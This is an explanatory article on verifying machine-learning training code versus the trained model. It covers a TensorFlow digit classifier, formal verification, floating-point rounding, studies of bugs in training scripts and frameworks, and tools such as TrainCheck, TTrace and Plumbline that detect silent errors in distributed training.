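# Verifying machine-learning code and verifying the trained model

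## Which parts of a machine-learning system are written, and which are learned?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People write the software that defines the function and adjusts the weights, but the values of the weights are learned through training. During training, the software runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes the weights a little so that the outputs improve.

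Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers have long applied it to ordinary software, including the flight controls of airliners. In machine learning, they can apply it to either the training pipeline or the learned model. The training pipeline is all the software that turns data into trained weights, from preparing the data to saving the result. The learned model is the function that the network computes with one particular setting of its weights. A very small system is enough to show the difference between them.

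### A digit classifier

The beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, trains a network to read handwritten digits. Its script has nine statements on sixteen lines. It loads MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of digits, each labelled with the correct digit, and divides the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255. It then defines a network, chooses a measure of error and a rule for changing the weights, trains the network and tests it.

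The network treats each picture as a list of 784 numbers, *x*. A hidden layer of 128 units comes next. Each unit multiplies every one of the 784 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products and one further weight (its bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. An output layer then computes ten scores from the 128 results in the same way, without the zeroing, and the digit with the highest score is the answer. In symbols:

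*h* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁),  *s* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

The hidden layer has 784 × 128 + 128 = 100,480 weights and the output layer has 128 × 10 + 10 = 1,290, which makes 101,770 in all. (Between the layers the script also places a step called dropout, which sets a random fifth of the 128 results to zero during training. It has no weights.)

The programmer chose the number of layers, their sizes, the zeroing rule, the scaling of the pixels and the measure of error, but none of the 101,770 weights. The script contains no description of a 7. If `mnist` is replaced in one line with `fashion_mnist`, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format, the same code trains a classifier of shirts and shoes. The length of the code also has little to do with the size of the network. Changing the layer size from 128 to 512 leaves the script the same length but gives the network 407,050 weights.

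### One training step

TensorFlow's script packs the whole of training into a single call. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for the other widely used library, writes the loop out. Stripped of the details of either library, it looks like this:

```
for pictures, answers in batches:
    scores    = network(pictures, weights)     # forward pass
    error     = loss(scores, answers)          # a single number
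    gradients = derivatives(error, weights)    # one per weight
    weights   = update(weights, gradients)
```

The digit classifier processes pictures in batches of 32, so its forward pass turns a 32-by-784 array of pixels into a 32-by-10 array of scores. In the libraries, such arrays are called tensors.

The loss measures the error. A standard formula converts the ten scores for a picture into ten probabilities, and the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right digit. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, and about 2.3 when the network gives every digit the same probability, 1/10. In the run that TensorFlow prints, the untrained network, with its random starting weights, gave the right digit for one picture a probability of 0.044, so the loss was 3.12. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the batch.

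The gradient has one entry for each weight, and that entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. The library computes all 101,770 entries by automatic differentiation, which mechanically transforms a program into one that also computes its derivatives.

Last comes the update. The simplest rule subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small constant, the learning rate:

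*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

PyTorch's tutorial uses a learning rate of 0.001, so a weight whose gradient is 0.5 falls by 0.0005. The digit script uses a more complex rule, Adam, which adjusts the size of each change based on earlier gradients. A PyTorch script must also reset the gradients to zero at every step, because by default the library adds new gradients to old ones.

The 60,000 training pictures make 1,875 batches, and the script goes through them five times, so training consists of 9,375 such steps. In TensorFlow's run, the trained network correctly classified 97.82% of the 10,000 test pictures, none of which it had trained on, and misclassified the other 218.

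### The software below the script

Nine statements can do all this because they rely on a great deal of other code. Multiplying a batch by the hidden layer's weights, a single operation, uses most of it.

The script specifies this operation with the word `Dense`. The framework, here TensorFlow, supplies the code for it, along with the code for the loss, the differentiation and the update rule. A compiler may then make the network's operations faster, for instance by combining the multiplication, the addition of the biases and the zeroing into one pass over the data. According to the log of the digit classifier's run, TensorFlow's compiler, XLA, compiled part of the computation. Kernels, small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), do the arithmetic. Nvidia, which makes the GPU used in that run, supplies libraries of kernels. One of them, cuBLAS, has many kernels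 for the same matrix product and chooses one based on the GPU's design and the matrix sizes, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

After training, serving code loads the saved weights and answers requests from users. This is a separate program, often written by different people, and it must prepare pictures exactly as the training script did. If it leaves out the step that divides pixel values by 255, the network receives inputs up to 255 times larger than any it trained on.

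Everything in this stack is ordinary written software. Only the weights that pass through it are learned.

### What it means to verify a program

The terms used in verification are older than most of machine learning and are easiest to learn from an ordinary program, such as binary search. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, that bound the part still to be searched, and computes the middle as `(low + high) / 2`.

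A specification states precisely what a program must do. For binary search, it might require the program to take any sorted list and any number, return the number's position if it is in the list, report its absence if it is not, and never read outside the list. Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Joshua Bloch explained in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that it still had a bug, as did Bloch's own version in Java's standard library.

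Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1,200,000,000 and `high` is 1,300,000,000, their sum exceeds the limit and wraps round to a negative number. The computed middle is then negative too, and the program crashes. Only a list of about a billion entries or more can trigger the fault, which was in Java's library for some nine years before it broke somebody's program. One of Bloch's repairs is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which always lies between the two positions.

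Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. It missed this bug because nobody in the 1980s was searching lists of a billion entries. Trying every input is rarely possible, even for small components. Dijkstra (1970) calculated in *Notes on Structured Programming* that fully testing one circuit for multiplying 27-bit integers would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

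Static analysis derives facts about a program's behaviour without running it, so it can cover all inputs at once. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) explain in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate, because no algorithm can answer every interesting question about every program. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws the errors that a specification rules out as a forbidden zone. A tester checks whether some of the program's possible runs enter this zone. A static analyser computes a region that contains all possible runs, and usually some impossible ones. If the region doesn't overlap the forbidden zone, no possible run can enter the zone. An analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property can fail.

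Sound analysers can produce false alarms, as binary search shows. An analyser that records only the range of each variable correctly warns that the sum of `low` and `high` may overflow, because each can come close to the 32-bit limit. It also warns about the repaired line, which is safe because `low` never exceeds `high` at that point. Separate ranges do not capture that relation. An analyser that tracks relations between variables can rule out the false alarm, but it needs more computation.

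Sound analysis works on large programs. In November 2003 Astrée, an analyser for C, proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analysis covered 132,000 lines in an hour and twenty minutes on a PC, without a false alarm. The proof covered faults such as division by zero and reading outside an array, but not how well the aircraft flew.

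Type checking is the form of static analysis that programmers encounter most often. A type checker confirms that each operation receives the right kind of value, such as a number rather than text. Java's type checker rejects a program that looks for a word in a list of integers, but it accepts the faulty sum because adding two integers gives an integer.

For richer specifications, people write proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which is software that checks every step. Whether one would have caught Bentley's error depends on how he described the program. He argued that the line sets the middle to the average of the two positions, which is true of mathematical integers but false of 32-bit ones. The proof assistant would have rejected that step if he had described the variables as 32-bit integers. If he had described them as unlimited integers, it would have accepted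 his proof, which would have been valid, but for a program slightly different from the one that runs.

A similar gap exists between a program's source code and the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Compiler verification closes this gap with a proof that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates. Equivalence checking instead proves, for two particular programs, that they give the same output on every allowed input.

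### Rounding

Neural networks have their own counterpart to Bentley's unlimited integers. Their mathematics uses real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds nearly every result. The common 32-bit format holds about seven decimal digits, as PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) notes. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format lie 8 apart. The number 100,000,001 does not exist there, and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. So the order of a sum matters:

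(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each hidden unit of the digit classifier adds up 784 products, and the script does not fix their order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and combine the parts, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Different GPU designs may also use different kernels, which add in different orders. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bit-identical results across releases or platforms, even for identical inputs.

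Most of these differences are in the last digits, but training can amplify them because every step starts from the result of the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. Such models can be equally accurate, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy between platforms for the same training run. Rounding can matter even when the weights stay fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the accuracy of one language model, which writes out long chains of reasoning, varied by up to 9% with the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. The model ran in a 16-bit format, which rounds coarsely.

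Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed this variation when they trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, which slowed the computation somewhat. Anyone can now replay a single step of that training on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Without such measures, the weights depend on the order in which a chip added the numbers, as well as on the script, the data and the random starting point.

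### Two questions

Verifying the code means checking that it does what its programmers intended. For the digit classifier, someone would have to check that the script scales the pixels correctly, that the library's gradients are the derivatives of the loss, that XLA's version of the network computes the same function as the original, and that the serving code prepares pictures the same way the training script did.

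Verifying the trained model means checking whether the function that the 101,770 numbers define behaves as its users need. A bank that wants to read cheques with it would ask whether it recognises a smudged 7, whether a stray pen mark can make it read a 1 as a 4, and what it does with a picture that is not a digit.

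## What bugs occur in programs that train neural networks?

A script that trains a network with TensorFlow or PyTorch can have bugs even if the framework and everything beneath it are correct. Since 2018, researchers have collected bugs in such scripts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and from GitHub, where programmers store code and its change history. They usually leave out bugs in the frameworks themselves, which other studies cover.

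### Three catalogues

In *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied 87 bugs from Stack Overflow and 88 from 11 GitHub projects, and reproduced 151 of the 175. Changes to TensorFlow itself caused the most bugs, 44, because new releases renamed functions or reordered their arguments and old scripts stopped working. Wrong model parameters or structure, such as a bad learning rate or a missing layer, caused 38 bugs, misuse of TensorFlow's functions caused 33, and tensors of the wrong shape caused 24. Of the 175 bugs, 112 produced an error and 40 produced poor accuracy or other unexpected output.

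*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam et al., 2019) reports 970 bugs found in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub changes involving five deep learning libraries. On average, over 66% of the bugs crashed the program. Data preparation was the stage with the most bugs (32%), followed by training (27%) and the choice of model (23%).

For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues asked developers directly about faults, which neither of the other two teams did. They first read 1,059 posts, issues and code changes, of which only 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more instances. The team sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings, then asked 21 other developers which of 15 groups of faults they had encountered. Thirteen of the groups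 had each been encountered by at least half of these developers. Nearly all (95%) had struggled with their training data, and most of those called the problem critical.

Wrong tensor shapes were the most frequent fault on Stack Overflow and GitHub, but the interviewees talked mostly about missing preprocessing and badly chosen network structures. They mentioned a shortage of training data 14 times, though it did not appear in any of the posts or code changes.

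Each of the five headings has a counterpart in the digit classifier:

| Heading | Bug in the digit classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The hidden layer lacks its zeroing rule | Silent, lower accuracy |
| Tensors and inputs | The script omits the step that turns each 28-by-28 picture into a list of 784 numbers | Crash |
| Training | The script divides the training labels by 255 | Silent, about 10% accuracy |
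| GPU usage | In a PyTorch version, the weights are on the GPU and the pictures in main memory | Crash |
| API (the functions a framework offers) | The script says `epochs`, but the installed version of Keras, the library that defines its layers, expects `nb_epoch` | Crash |

Without the zeroing rule, the two layers collapse into one:

*s* = *W*₂(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x* + (*W*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

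The hidden layer then adds nothing that a single layer could not do. Training still runs normally, and the network still reads most digits.

The bug with the labels really happened. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow question about a digit classifier that was right only 10% of the time. The accepted answer pointed to a probable typo, in which the script rescaled the training labels instead of the test pictures. Correcting it raised the accuracy to 95%. In TensorFlow's digit script, the same mistake would turn the labels 0 to 9 into fractions below 0.04, and the loss function, which needs whole numbers, would round them all down to 0. The network would learn to answer 0 every time, which is right for about a tenth of the test pictures.

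Bugs of the same type may or may not crash the program. A wrong input usually causes a crash, because frameworks check tensor shapes when an operation runs. But one developer told Humbatova and colleagues about loading images with the colour channels first instead of last. The program ran anyway, and the developer never understood how.

### Silent bugs in PyTorch scripts

A silent bug gives wrong results without a crash, exception or warning. For *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, Hong, Sun and colleagues searched 14,523 posts from PyTorch's forum for silent bugs. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, and two of the researchers read the rest and found 365 silent bugs. Of these, 54% came from the way the script trained or ran the network, 25% from the model, 16% from the data and 5% from the use of GPUs. About 80% caused abnormal output, such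 as a loss that would not fall, and most of the others slowed the program or had symptoms that fit no group.

Several of the recurring mistakes would take only one line in a PyTorch version of the digit classifier. One is to forget `optimizer.zero_grad()`, the call that resets the gradients at every step. With the simplest update rule, step *t* then becomes

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₜ)

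By the end of the first pass through the data, each update includes 1,875 gradients, nearly all computed with earlier weights.

Wrong choices of loss or activation function caused 62 of the 365 bugs, more than any other root cause. A typical one involves softmax, the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. PyTorch's cross-entropy loss applies softmax itself, but some programmers also put it at the end of the network. The loss function then receives numbers between 0 and 1 where it expects unrestricted scores. Suppose the network is certain and right, with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The second softmax turns that 1 into

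*e* / (*e* + 9) ≈ 0.232

so the loss can never fall below −ln 0.232 ≈ 1.46. The order of the ten scores stays the same, however, so the network can still learn to read digits.

Another bug is leaving dropout on after training. Dropout sets randomly chosen hidden activations to zero, so a trained network that still uses it can give different answers for the same picture. In PyTorch, calling `model.eval()` switches dropout off.

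Hong and colleagues also wrote a static analyser, PYSIASSIST, that searches a script for twelve such patterns. In a test on 192 pieces of code from forums, it found 85.3% of the bugs, and 92.4% of its warnings were correct. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the test included only bugs that matched the twelve patterns. About half of the 365 bugs fit no common pattern. For example, code that sets the learning rate too high has the same form as code that sets it correctly.

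### Why these bugs are hard to notice

A wrong answer from binary search proves that the program has a bug, but a misread digit does not prove that the digit classifier has one, because the classifier misreads 218 of its 10,000 test pictures even when its code is correct. Programmers therefore judge their scripts by overall accuracy and by whether the loss keeps falling. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, object that this does not solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance what accuracy a correct program should reach on a new task.

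Training can also succeed despite bugs. Each step moves the weights towards a lower loss for the program as written, bugs included, and the remaining weights can often make up for a broken part. In a digit classifier, one wrong number among hundreds rarely changes which digit gets the highest score. Zhang and colleagues found four bugs that left accuracy and loss at the desired level and that programmers discovered only by reading the code.

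Even visibly poor results can have many causes other than a bug, such as too little data, noisy labels, an unsuitable learning rate or a network that is too small. Fixing one of these can improve the results while the bug remains. Hong and colleagues point out that someone who has forgotten to call `zero_grad()` may clean up the data, see better accuracy and conclude that the data was the problem.

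In one Stack Overflow question from Zhang's collection, a network for a yes-or-no task never got above 69% accuracy. About 69% of the examples were labeled zero, so the user suspected that the network was predicting zero every time. The user tried other optimizers, loss functions and batch sizes without success. The mistake was in the line that computed the accuracy, which used the network's raw scores without first converting them to probabilities.

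Randomness can make even bugs that crash the program hard to detect. One TensorFlow tutorial on recognizing digits computed the loss by multiplying each digit's label (1 for the right digit, 0 for the others) by the logarithm of its probability. If the probability of a wrong digit rounds to zero, the program computes 0 × ln 0, which is not a number. The tutorial worked on its original data, but on another dataset it crashed after around 8,000 training steps, with the exact step varying between runs. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, one run might fail at step 7,900 and the next at 8,100, so a programmer who always stops at 8,000 could easily miss the bug. The recommended fix is to add a tiny constant to each probability.

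### Checks that run with the program

Experienced programmers have rules of thumb for catching these bugs early, such as checking the loss before training starts or testing whether the network can memorise a single batch. Ben Braiek and Khomh automated many such rules for TensorFlow in TheDeepChecker, a tool that tests properties of the program before, during and after training. In their experiments on injected and real bugs, it detected unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies its rules to training logs.

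*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a newer tool for PyTorch, needs only an untrained model and one batch, and runs 18 checks in a single call that typically takes about a second. One compares the starting loss with the value for pure guessing, which for ten digits is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Another replaces the first picture in the batch with a copy of the second and checks that the other pictures' scores stay the same. A third trains on the batch until the loss has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. The doubled softmax passes the first of these checks because its loss starts near 2.30, but it fails the third because its loss cannot fall below 1.46, which is above the required 0.23.

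Gwardys tested the tool by injecting 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 working models that had not been used to develop it. The tool detected 78% of the 2,561 faulty versions. Training on one batch, a popular check, caught only 22% when used alone, because most of the injected bugs do not stop the loss from falling. Monitoring the gradients, weights and loss over 100 training steps caught 48%. The tool also reported failures in 11 of the 191 unmodified models, although many of these were real problems, such as an input that had no effect. It found a real bug in one of the models used to develop it, a widely used image network whose scores for one picture depended on which other pictures were in the batch.

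The tool did much worse on bugs that people had actually written. Gwardys took 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow. Thirteen crashed and six were really questions, which left nine silent bugs. Only three of the nine were in the part of the program that the tool examines, and it flagged all three. The others were in the surrounding code. One script, for example, shuffled the pictures and the labels separately, so that they no longer matched. The tool also can't detect a missing `zero_grad()`, because it takes its own training steps and never runs the user's loop. It would probably miss the divided labels too, because a network can easily learn that 32 pictures are all zeros. High detection rates on injected bugs are therefore a poor guide to how many real ones such a tool will find.

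### How far to trust the catalogues

The studies leave it unclear what share of bugs are silent. Ben Braiek and Khomh state that the vast majority are, citing Zhang's and Humbatova's work among their evidence. But 64% of the bugs Zhang studied produced an error, and two-thirds of those Islam studied caused a crash. The true share of silent bugs may well be higher than these counts suggest, because people post about bugs they notice, such as crashes, and unnoticed bugs never enter a catalogue. Hong's collection has the same gap, since it includes only posts with a solution.

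Stack Overflow also attracts beginners. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed some of the site's most active answerers, who all said that its questions did not fully represent the problems of working developers. One described the questions and those problems as "two worlds, completely different worlds". The team also inspected 100 randomly chosen fixes and issues from GitHub projects that use deep learning. Of these, 97 concerned ordinary programming errors, which the team then filtered out. The catalogues therefore describe bugs peculiar to machine learning, though most bugs in such projects may be kinds found in any software.

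Some of the findings are dated. Many of the version problems in Zhang's data came from projects moving to TensorFlow 1.0. Another 17 bugs arose because programmers misunderstood how TensorFlow then worked. A script first built a graph of operations and ran it later, not necessarily in the order of the lines. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs operations line by line by default. Two of the five libraries Islam studied, Caffe and Theano, have largely fallen out of use.

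Researchers also turn these collections into benchmarks for debugging tools. To check how faithful such benchmarks are, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five of them and judged 305 suitable for study. They checked whether each fault's faulty code, fix and training data matched the original source, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all these criteria. In the benchmark's version of the digit classifier with rescaled labels, the "fix" also changed two activation functions and the batch size, so a tool that identified the batch size as the fault could appear to be correct. The team then tried to reproduce 90 faults, including shape errors for which realistic data hardly matters, and succeeded with 49.

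Deciding what counts as a bug is harder. Islam's collection includes a digit classifier whose accuracy was stuck at 55%. The suggested fix was to replace Adam with a simpler update rule and use a learning rate of 0.01. Adam works well in TensorFlow's digit script, and nothing indicates that the stuck program computed it incorrectly. Humbatova's 92 types also include too few layers and too little training data. These are real problems for a developer, but a proof of correctness needs a specification that the program can violate. The rule *w* ← *w* − *ηg* is such a specification, and a script without `zero_grad()` violates it. No comparable rule establishes that 128 hidden units are enough, or that Adam is the right choice for a given set of pictures.

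## What bugs occur in frameworks and large-scale training systems?

A correct script can still train a faulty model if the framework it uses has a bug. In October 2021, TensorFlow had about 3.1 million lines of code and PyTorch about 1.8 million. A bug in any of those lines can affect every script that uses that code.

### A thousand framework bugs

In *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022) studied 1,000 bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch and two smaller frameworks, MXNet and DL4J. They found the bugs through code changes that developers had accepted as fixes, and two of the researchers independently labelled each bug's cause, symptom and location. Just over half of the bugs crashed the program, and 188 stopped the framework from building or installing. Another 243 gave wrong results without a crash.

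Five causes account for two-thirds of the bugs. The table adds arithmetic errors, which were rarer but mostly silent.

| Cause | Bugs | Crash | Wrong results, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation of an algorithm | 152 | 94 | 40 |
| Wrong data type | 142 | 95 | 32 |
| Wrong configuration | 134 | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong tensor shape | 122 | 80 | 39 |
| Misuse of a library function | 118 | 60 | 36 |
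| Arithmetic error | 34 | 11 | 21 |
| All thirteen causes | 1,000 | 514 | 243 |

One of the arithmetic errors was a minus sign in MXNet where a plus sign belonged. Programmers can use negative numbers to count positions from the end of an array, so in an array of 10 entries, −1 means position 10 + (−1) = 9. MXNet instead computed 10 − (−1) = 11 and got the wrong batch size.

Nearly a third of the shape bugs inside frameworks were silent and caused no crash, even though frameworks check shapes when an operation runs. In one, PyTorch padded the input of a convolution (an operation that slides a small filter over a picture) along the wrong dimensions, so every later step computed with wrong values.

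The code for individual operations, such as convolutions, had 260 bugs, more than any other part of the frameworks. Developers observed 551 of the 1,000 bugs during training, which can run for hours or days before anyone sees a wrong result.

Models too large for one GPU need additional software to divide the work among many. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models*, examined 308 resolved bugs in three such frameworks: Microsoft's DeepSpeed, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and HPC-AI Tech's Colossal-AI. Only nine of the bugs came from Megatron-LM, so the results mostly describe the other two. Crashes, wrong results and failed builds were again the most common symptoms, and most of the causes were familiar too. For example, one configuration set a communication buffer to 12T, which developers later cut to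 12 megabytes.

Four kinds of cause came from splitting up the work: data on the wrong device, faulty communication between machines, mishandled pieces of a tensor, and processes that interfere with each other. In one case, a process cleared a shared list of gradients while others were still using it. In another, a failed machine did not report its error, so the main machine kept showing it as running normally.

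Such bugs can take a lot of hardware to reproduce. One appeared only with a large model on eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a user with less hardware could not reproduce it. The fixes are often small, though, with 48% changing ten lines or fewer.

### One sum too many

Frameworks can divide training in several ways. In data parallelism, every GPU holds the whole model and processes different examples. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a part of each large layer, and the GPUs combine their results. Every GPU keeps a full copy of small sets of weights, such as those that rescale the numbers passing through a layer, because they take up little memory.

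Suppose eight GPUs share a layer in this way. Each one sees only its own part of the computation, so for a weight that all eight hold, it may compute only a part of the gradient. The true gradient is the sum of the parts:

*g* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈

The GPUs get it with an operation called all-reduce, which adds the eight numbers and gives every GPU the total. All eight GPUs then make the same update, so their copies of the weight stay equal.

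Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, found a framework that did this twice for some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. After the first all-reduce every GPU already held *g*. The second added those eight totals together:

*g* + *g* + … + *g* = 8*g*

If the true gradient is 0.5, each GPU now has a gradient of 4. With the simplest update rule and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.004 instead of 0.0005.

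This bug has few visible symptoms. The tensors have the right shapes, and the eight copies of the weight still agree because they all receive the same wrong gradient. The loss falls because most other weights train normally. The bug disappears on a single GPU, where the missing sum would change nothing, so any test that uses only one GPU will pass.

The harm depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor of 8. But many training runs also clip gradients, scaling them all down together when their overall size exceeds a limit. The inflated gradients can push the overall size past that limit, which shrinks the updates of weights whose gradients were correct.

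The opposite mistake, failing to coordinate GPUs, makes the copies drift apart. This happened in 2022 during the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, which took 384 GPUs three and a half months. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bug made DeepSpeed clip gradients on only the first GPU for layers that every GPU held in full, so the GPUs updated their copies differently.

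Loss and accuracy looked normal. The differences matter when someone merges the pieces of the model into one file, which holds only one version of each weight. BLOOM's developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating another error, and spent nine more days merging the weights and limiting the damage. When Jiang, Zhou and their team reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

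### Rules learned from correct programs

Checking that all copies of a weight were equal would have exposed the BLOOM bug early. This equality is an invariant, a rule that should hold throughout a run. Writing every useful invariant by hand is impractical because frameworks change constantly and many invariants hold only under particular conditions.

The same team built TrainCheck to infer invariants automatically. It first runs training programs that are probably correct, such as tutorials, and records their function calls and the changes in their weights. It then uses general templates to generate possible relations between the recorded values, keeps those that the records support, and works out when each one applies. For instance, copies of a weight must agree only if the framework has not split that weight among the GPUs. Megatron-LM marks these unsplit weights with `tensor_model_parallel=False`.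 TrainCheck can then check the resulting rules while a different model trains.

The tool TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step, while existing methods caught two, according to University of Michigan's *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025). It also found six unknown bugs in widely used training libraries. Developers confirmed all six and had fixed three by publication.

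The rules cover errors in the code, not poor choices such as an unsuitable learning rate. They are also limited to relations that the templates can express. The rule that copies must be equal catches the BLOOM bug but cannot catch the extra all-reduce, because all eight copies still agree afterward.

To prepare for this work, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User scripts caused 32% and frameworks another 32%. The rest, over a third, came mostly from mathematical operations, faulty hardware and compilers, so correct scripts and frameworks would not have prevented them.

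### Comparison with a single GPU

Comparing the gradients with those of a correct run does reveal an extra sum. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that makes this comparison. The tool gives a single-GPU program and its divided version the same starting weights and data, runs one training step in each, and records each layer's inputs, outputs and gradients. It then reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs and compares them with the single-GPU values.

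The values will not match exactly even if the code is correct, because dividing the work changes the order of the sums and therefore the rounding. TTrace estimates how large a difference rounding can cause by running the single-GPU program a second time with its inputs altered by about one rounding error and measuring how much each layer's results change. Differences well above this estimate suggest a bug.

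A theorem supports the method by showing that if each layer amplifies small changes only slightly, the expected relative rounding error after *L* layers is roughly proportional to *Lε*, where *ε* is the relative rounding error of the number format. The team proved that the layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models, very probably meet this condition when training starts. In its experiments, rounding errors stayed around *ε*, while two bugs it examined closely caused errors of around 100*ε*.

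One faulty layer can make all later layers look wrong. TTrace finds the faulty layer by overwriting every layer's inputs with the same values in the two programs it compares, so an error in one layer doesn't reach the next.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers had reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library. It also found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. In one of the known bugs, the embedding layer looked up the wrong entries when the framework split it. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct program's loss by 3%, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

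The comparison needs a version of the model small enough for one GPU, and it cannot reveal a mistake that both programs share. The team considered proving the two programs equivalent instead, but judged it infeasible to translate complex distributed programs and their GPU kernels into formulas, and too slow to solve the formulas. (Another system, TrainVerify, does prove such equivalences for execution plans.)

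### Sixty-one problems in new models

Shared mistakes are a particular risk when a framework first supports a new model, because the single-GPU and multi-GPU versions may use the same new code. Comparing results from CPUs and GPUs has a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which such comparisons missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

Their own system, Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, takes none of its references from the code under test. It compares the loaded weights with the files that the model's developer released, and the formatted training text with the official template. It recomputes the loss and the optimizer's update at higher precision. For the layers themselves, it runs one training step and compares the gradients with those from the model's own published implementation, which it runs on an ordinary processor. The relative error is

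*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ref‖ / ‖*g*ref‖

where the bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. For weights that receive 8 times their gradient, *s* = 7. A group of weights fails if *s* exceeds four times the measured noise. The limit of four leaves a fairly narrow margin: steps without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and the smallest error among steps that failed because of a known defect was 4.35 times.

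In September and October 2026 the Amazon team applied Plumbline to five language models on three frameworks, in 13 combinations. An AI coding agent chose and ran the checks, and a person approved its plans and confirmed each problem. They found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, and sorted them into seven patterns:

| Pattern | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text or its labels differ from the official format | 12 | 11 | GLM-5.3-Flash received no training on the token that ends a reply, so it did not learn to stop |
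| Layers fail when the framework splits them, packs several documents together or uses another kernel | 14 | 6 | Some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received 8 times their gradient |
| Failures depend on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Memory use in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next grew with the square of the length, and training stopped at step 2 |
| The optimizer loses or misapplies updates | 7 | 4 | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value |
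| A resumed run differs from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash forgot how many steps it had taken |
| Converting the model between file formats alters it | 10 | 5 | Two frameworks' exports left out a component of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next never finished its first step |

Rounding explains the lost updates. To save memory, the framework stored and updated the weights in a 16-bit format, with a learning rate of 0.000005. Near 0.05, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00024 apart. A change of 0.000005 is far smaller than half that gap, so the result rounds back to the old weight. The loss looked normal, although most of the sampled weights that should have changed did not.

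At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed Plumbline's convergence checks. These checks train the model for 100 steps on each of several kinds of text and confirm that the run follows its recipe and stays stable. They do not check whether the loss has the right value, so a run of gpt-oss-20b passed even though wrongly transposed weights made its loss start at 17.08 instead of 1.48. An engineer who knew the right starting value would have noticed that error, but the starting loss would not have revealed the lost updates.

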